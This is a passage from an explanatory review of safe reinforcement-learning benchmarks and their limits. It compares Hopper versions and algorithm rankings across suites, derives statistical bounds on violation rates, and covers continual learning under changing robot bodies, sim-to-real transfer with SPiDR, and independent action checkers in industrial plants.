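| SustainGym | Discrete, continuous or both | Cuts values back to their limits and lowers the reward | No |
| 51-generator benchmark (Pramita and O'Sullivan) | On/off switches | Overrides or blocks forbidden switches; lowers the reward for shortages and surpluses | No |
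| SafeOR-Gym (Ramanujam and colleagues) | Continuous numbers, some turned into whole numbers | Repairs most infeasible actions and adds to the cost | Yes |

PC-Gym simulates chemical processes with disturbances and operating limits. Ramanujam and colleagues group it with benchmark suites that offer only the standard Gymnasium interface, which algorithms for constrained problems can't use directly.

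The SafeOR-Gym paper also argues that OR-Gym and SustainGym have simpler constraints than its own suite, and that simple rules of thumb often work well on OR-Gym's classic problems. It says such rules typically break constraints in SafeOR-Gym, except on the inventory problem.

Pramita and O'Sullivan use action repair in some experiments and masking in others. In action repair, the environment overrides a forbidden switch after the agent chooses it, so the agent learns from an action that never took place. Masking removes forbidden switches from the agent's options before it chooses, so the agent learns only from actions that the environment carried out. PPO ran too many generators under both methods, so repair was not the cause of that problem.

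Masking works well for rules that apply to one switch at a time, such as a minimum up-time. It is harder to use when a rule depends on several amounts together, as in blending, because whether one flow is permitted depends on the others.

The missing cost signal is easier to add. Ramanujam and colleagues' wrapper, which connects their environments to algorithms for constrained problems, has fewer than 50 lines of code. A designer who adapts OR-Gym or SustainGym in the same way must still decide which penalties to move from the reward to the cost, and that decision determines which policies count as safe.

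## What can benchmark results say about use in safety-critical systems?

A grid operator who reads that an algorithm came first on a safety benchmark might want to use it to schedule generators. That decision depends on four assumptions:

- The benchmark task resembles the operator's system in the ways that affect safety.
- The score counts the outcomes that the operator wants to avoid.
- An algorithm that ranks well on the benchmark will also rank well on the operator's problem.
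- The tests included enough episodes to reveal rare failures.

To schedule a generator, the operator would train a new policy with the same algorithm, because the benchmark policy can only steer a simulated robot. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, distinguish a benchmark from a simulator of one particular machine. An engineer can measure how the simulator differs from the real machine, then train the machine's controller in simulation. Researchers use a benchmark to compare algorithms, hoping the results apply to a wider class of problems. A good benchmark result is therefore a reason to try an algorithm, but only tests of the new policy can show that it is safe.

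The operator can check what a score counts by reading the task's specification. HalfCheetah's score does not record speed-limit violations. SafeOR-Gym's cost for unit commitment leaves out power shortages, so an operator worried about blackouts would have to check unmet demand separately. The other three assumptions are harder to check.

### Two versions of Hopper

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite each have a version that runs on MuJoCo. Voelcker and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm that does well on one version should also do well on the other, because the robot and its goal are nearly the same.

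| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Torso, thigh, leg and foot, with three controlled joints | One more link in the torso and one more controlled joint |
| Reward per step | Bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque | Between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to 1,000 steps, but the fallen robot earns nothing |

They trained SAC and two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, on each version with 30 random seeds. Model-based algorithms also learn to predict how the robot will move. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the Control Suite version, SAC performed poorly and the two model-based algorithms earned no reward. A researcher would therefore have recommended a model-based algorithm after testing only on Gym, but SAC after testing only on the Control Suite.

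The rule that ends an episode when the robot falls explains only part of the reversal. When Voelcker and colleagues changed the Gym version so that episodes continued after a fall, SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before, while MBPO did badly. ALM's failure on the Control Suite must therefore have another cause, such as the extra joint or the different reward, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

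A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, shows how much a minor rule can affect what an algorithm learns. It learns without any reward, by finding behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In its original tests on the Gym Hopper, it learned a variety of movements. On the Control Suite version, where falling doesn't end the episode, it mostly learned to fall into different poses and stay there, because static poses are the easiest behaviours to tell apart.

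The study shows that a ranking of algorithms can fail to carry over between two tasks that look almost identical, though it covers only one robot and four algorithms. All four were first published with results on Gym's Hopper, and their settings came from that work, but moderate retuning did not fix the poor results of the two model-based ones. Model-based learning can still work on the Control Suite version, where another such algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well. Voelcker and colleagues contrast the change in ranking with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose rankings held up when other researchers built a new test set. A power grid differs from a hopping robot far more than the two Hoppers differ from each other, so the operator has little reason to expect the ranking to hold there.

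### P3O on robots and on planning problems

Three safe algorithms appear in both CRAX, the suite of simulated robots, and SafeOR-Gym, the suite of planning problems. The SafeOR-Gym columns cover the eight test cases in its main comparison.

| Algorithm | CRAX: wins out of 24 | CRAX: share of results under the cost limit | SafeOR-Gym: cases under the cost limit | SafeOR-Gym: cases also within 35% of the optimum | SafeOR-Gym: cases as best performer |
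|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

P3O won most often on CRAX, but on SafeOR-Gym it was never the best performer and never came within 35% of the optimum while meeting the limit. This reversal can't be attributed to the planning problems alone, because the suites also use different implementations, amounts of training and ranking rules. A win on CRAX requires a cost under 25, whereas SafeOR-Gym doesn't use that limit to choose the best performer. Still, an operator who chose P3O for its CRAX results would have made a poor choice for these planning problems.

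Ramanujam and colleagues also compared each algorithm's results at the end of training with its results in evaluation. They called a gap significant if the results differed by more than 100 and by more than 30%. P3O had a significant gap in cost in four of the eight cases (inventory, blending and both versions of maintenance). Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that P3O's penalty may adapt too late or too erratically, especially where a small change in an action makes it infeasible.

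A gap can also mean that the finished policy is better than it looked in training. On the inventory problem, P3O had a cost of zero in evaluation, so its average cost at the end of training must have been above 100, probably because the agent was still trying random actions. If it had been learning in a real warehouse, the training cost would describe what happened there. Anyone using a published cost therefore needs to know whether it comes from training or evaluation, and which of the two is closer to the intended use.

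### How many episodes without a violation are enough?

Even a test on exactly the right task can miss a rare failure. Suppose a policy has probability p of breaking a safety rule in any one episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability that it completes n episodes without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long run of clean episodes would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

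(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.26, so after ten episodes without a violation, a policy could still plausibly break the rule in about one episode out of four. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation per episode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
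| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

SafeOR-Gym uses 10 evaluation episodes and CRAX uses 128. An upper bound of 2.3% on the violation rate may be good enough for comparing algorithms, but if a company ran 1,000 robots for one episode a day, that rate would mean about 23 robots breaking the rule every day.

In unit commitment, one episode is one day of operation. Running 30,000 days without a violation would take about 82 years on a real grid, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, and its reliability would depend on the simulator's accuracy. If one violation occurs, showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 episodes instead of 30,000.

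The calculation applies to episodes with no violations, a much stricter standard than the average cost below 25 that Tomilin and colleagues require. A policy that broke a rule on 20 steps in each of the 128 episodes would pass, so a "safe" result on CRAX does not imply that the violation rate is below 2.3%.

The episodes also have to be independent samples of the conditions the policy will operate in. Ten episodes of one deterministic SafeOR-Gym case repeat the same conditions, so they add no information about a colder day or a failed transmission line.

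This is easy to improve because Ramanujam and colleagues store the data for each problem in files separate from the code, so a tester can change the demand or the equipment without rewriting the environment. They used this design to add random compressor failures to the maintenance problem. A tester could generate thousands of days of demand in the same way, but the resulting bound would only cover the kinds of days the generator produces.

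Each random seed produces a new policy, so running more seeds shows how reliably the algorithm trains but doesn't further test the one policy the operator will use. Tomilin and colleagues found that on their hardest tasks the confidence interval was still about ±30% of the average score after 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. An operator who retrains a policy, even with the same algorithm and settings, has to test the new one from the beginning.

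### Delays, poor sensors and changing equipment

On real equipment, signals arrive late, sensors miss things, parts wear out, and training data is slow and expensive to collect. The standard tasks leave out these problems.

A short delay can turn a safe action into an unsafe one. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If its brakes respond a quarter of a second late, it travels another 5 metres before slowing and needs 45. A policy trained without the delay could wait until the car was 42 metres from a wall to brake, and the car would hit the wall. Delays of this size are realistic. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm trained in simulation with random delays of up to 250 milliseconds in closing its gripper. The arm's policy made 15 decisions a second, so the longest delay lasted nearly four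 decisions.

Poor sensing was a problem for a robot hand that had to turn a cube to a series of target positions. The cube's position was estimated from a single camera, and the fingers sometimes blocked its view. In the standard version of HalfCheetah, by contrast, the policy receives exact joint angles and speeds at every step.

Changes in the equipment are harder to prepare for. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) removed one of the robot's legs in the version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit. They restored the leg after a million steps, later removed the other one, and continued in this way through eight stages. The speed limit stayed at about 3.2 metres per second throughout.

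The paper's results table includes standard safe algorithms and the paper's own algorithm, Safe EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in earlier stages. "Forgetting" is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of the reward it had gained by learning.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
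|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled penalty | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

The safe algorithms broke the limit far less than PPO did. But for every method whose costs Coursey and colleagues plotted over training, violations rose at the start of each new stage, even though the rule stayed the same. A policy trained to stay under a speed limit with both legs working learns which torques keep that body under the limit. The same torques can produce a different speed when the body changes. A low cost on an unchanging benchmark therefore doesn't show that a policy will still obey the rule after a motor weakens.

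Safe EWC has the lowest average cost in the table, but its standard deviation across runs was 452, larger than the average. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO completed about 85% of its attempts, but its violations jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, including the second time the button task came up. Safe EWC avoided the jump but completed only 14% of its attempts. Coursey and colleagues conclude that no existing method solves the problem.

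These tests were in some ways easier than real use. The algorithms that required a signal when the robot changed received one, and the safety limit was soft. Real wear is often gradual, which would make changes easier to adapt to but harder to detect. The agents also had plenty of time to train. One million steps of HalfCheetah is almost 14 hours of running, and few owners would let a damaged robot train for that long.

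Coursey and colleagues say CartPole is a poor test of whether an algorithm can adapt to new dynamics, because adapting is relatively simple there. An algorithm could pass a version of CartPole with changing dynamics and still fail on a machine that has to move in a substantially different way after each change.

### From simulation to physical robots

The best argument for simulated benchmarks is that policies trained in simulation now control physical robots. Zakka and colleagues transferred policies to six robots in less than eight weeks, using a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. Three were humanoids. A fourth, the four-legged Unitree Go1, learned to follow speed commands, balance on its front or hind legs, and get up after a fall. It walked on grass and concrete and recovered from a kick while moving at about 2 metres per second.

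For walking, the paper mainly describes the results and links to videos. For handling objects, it reports trials on the real machines:

| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a cube in a robot hand | 10 | Between 1 and 27 successful turns before a failure, with a median of 3.5 |
| Push a block to a set position and angle | 35 | 86% success |
| Pick up a small block, using camera images | 12 | 100% success |

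These results are impressive for policies that had never handled a real object before, but they are only modest evidence of reliability. With twelve successes in twelve trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 22%.

The successes are evidence that MuJoCo's physics is accurate enough to train useful controllers for these robots and that the learning algorithms work outside the simulator. The standard tasks played some part in developing those algorithms. SAC was first published with results on Gym's Hopper, and it has since trained controllers for a physical race car and a Go1.

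The successes don't show that a high score on HalfCheetah or Humanoid predicts good behaviour on a real machine. Zakka and colleagues used models of the specific robots they owned, added noise to the sensors, and varied properties such as mass and friction during training. They then trained the Go1 on simulated rough ground before it walked outdoors. Their framework also includes most of the Control Suite, which they describe as entry-level tasks for learning the software.

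A robot that walks well may still break its safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a Go1, a four-legged robot, starting with policies trained by domain randomization, the common practice of training on many copies of a simulator with different physical properties. These policies stayed within their safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots.

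Averaging is one reason this can happen. If five simulated cars have costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, their average cost is 20, which is within a limit of 25. But if the real car behaves like the fifth one, its cost will be 60. The real car may also differ from all five. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings used in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke the limit when they tested it in a more realistic simulator.

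Their own method, SPiDR, makes the policy more cautious wherever the simulators disagree:

1. At each step, it runs the same action from the same state in several simulators with different physical properties.
2. It measures how widely the predicted next states vary, and calls this v.
3. It replaces the cost c with c + λv, where λ sets the degree of caution.
4. It trains the policy with any ordinary algorithm for constrained problems.

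For example, a policy that breaks a rule on 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode is normally within a limit of 25. If λv averages 0.01 per step, the policy's adjusted cost is 20 + 10 = 30, which exceeds the limit, so the policy has to be more cautious.

As and colleagues prove that a policy's real cost is at most its simulated cost plus a term that grows with the difference between the simulator and reality. If the added penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that meets the cost limit in training will also meet it on the robot. But nobody can calculate the term from simulation alone, so the guarantee depends on the simulators being reasonably close to the real machine and on λ being large enough.

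SPiDR met the limit on both robots, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1, with little loss of performance. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. The Go1 completed every trial without falling when trained with SPiDR, but followed commands in only 12% of trials when trained with the default settings of RAMU, an existing method for coping with inaccurate simulators.

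The policies trained entirely in simulation, but λ was not chosen entirely there. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They report that the first, most cautious policy was already safe, so the later trials were for improving performance. Someone who started with too small a value would find out when the robot violated the safety constraint. Such violations may be acceptable with a toy-sized car, but a power grid operator would want to avoid them.

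Small tasks were useful in this work too. As and colleagues used a version of CartPole to plot where the simulators disagreed. Disagreement grew with the size of the push and was greatest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference in force determines which way it falls. This matches the physics, which is a good sign that the measure works. An error in the code would be much easier to notice on CartPole than on a humanoid. The researchers also varied the strength of the cart's motor and found one value of λ that met the limit at every strength they tried, although this reduced the reward somewhat.

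Another way to check the code is to run it on a small planning problem with a known optimum. If a policy beats that optimum without violating any safety constraints, the code probably contains a mistake.

### Safeguards in an industrial plant

The evidence from robots doesn't apply directly to power stations and chemical plants. A company can let a small robot fall a few times while adjusting a setting, and can watch every trial. ExxonMobil helped fund SafeOR-Gym and one of its researchers co-wrote it, but the policies trained in it have run only simulated plants.

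Ramanujam and colleagues point out that current safe algorithms mostly rely on penalties, or on correcting an action after the policy has chosen it, neither of which guarantees a feasible decision. They suggest enforcing hard rules while the policy is choosing an action, or building the rules into the neural network so it can output only permitted actions. They also suggest combining learned policies with optimisation, as Pramita and O'Sullivan did for 51 generators.

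A separate check on each action also reduces the amount of testing that the policy needs. Suppose a policy has completed 128 simulated episodes without proposing a forbidden action, so its rate of doing so is probably below 2.3% per episode. The plant adds an independent program that blocks forbidden actions. Testers feed it 300 different forbidden actions and it blocks them all, which puts its failure rate below about 1%. If the policy proposes at most one forbidden action per episode, the chance that one gets through is then roughly

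0.023 × 0.01 = 0.00023

or about 1 in 4,300 episodes. Reaching the same figure by testing the policy alone would take about 13,000 clean episodes. The combined estimate is a little less certain, because either of the two bounds could be wrong, but the testers can produce forbidden actions on purpose instead of waiting for the policy to make a mistake.

The multiplication is valid only if the policy and the checker fail independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, the policy may propose a dangerous action exactly when the checker can't detect it. Blocking an action also doesn't help when every remaining option breaks a rule, for example when an earlier shutdown has left too few generators to meet demand.
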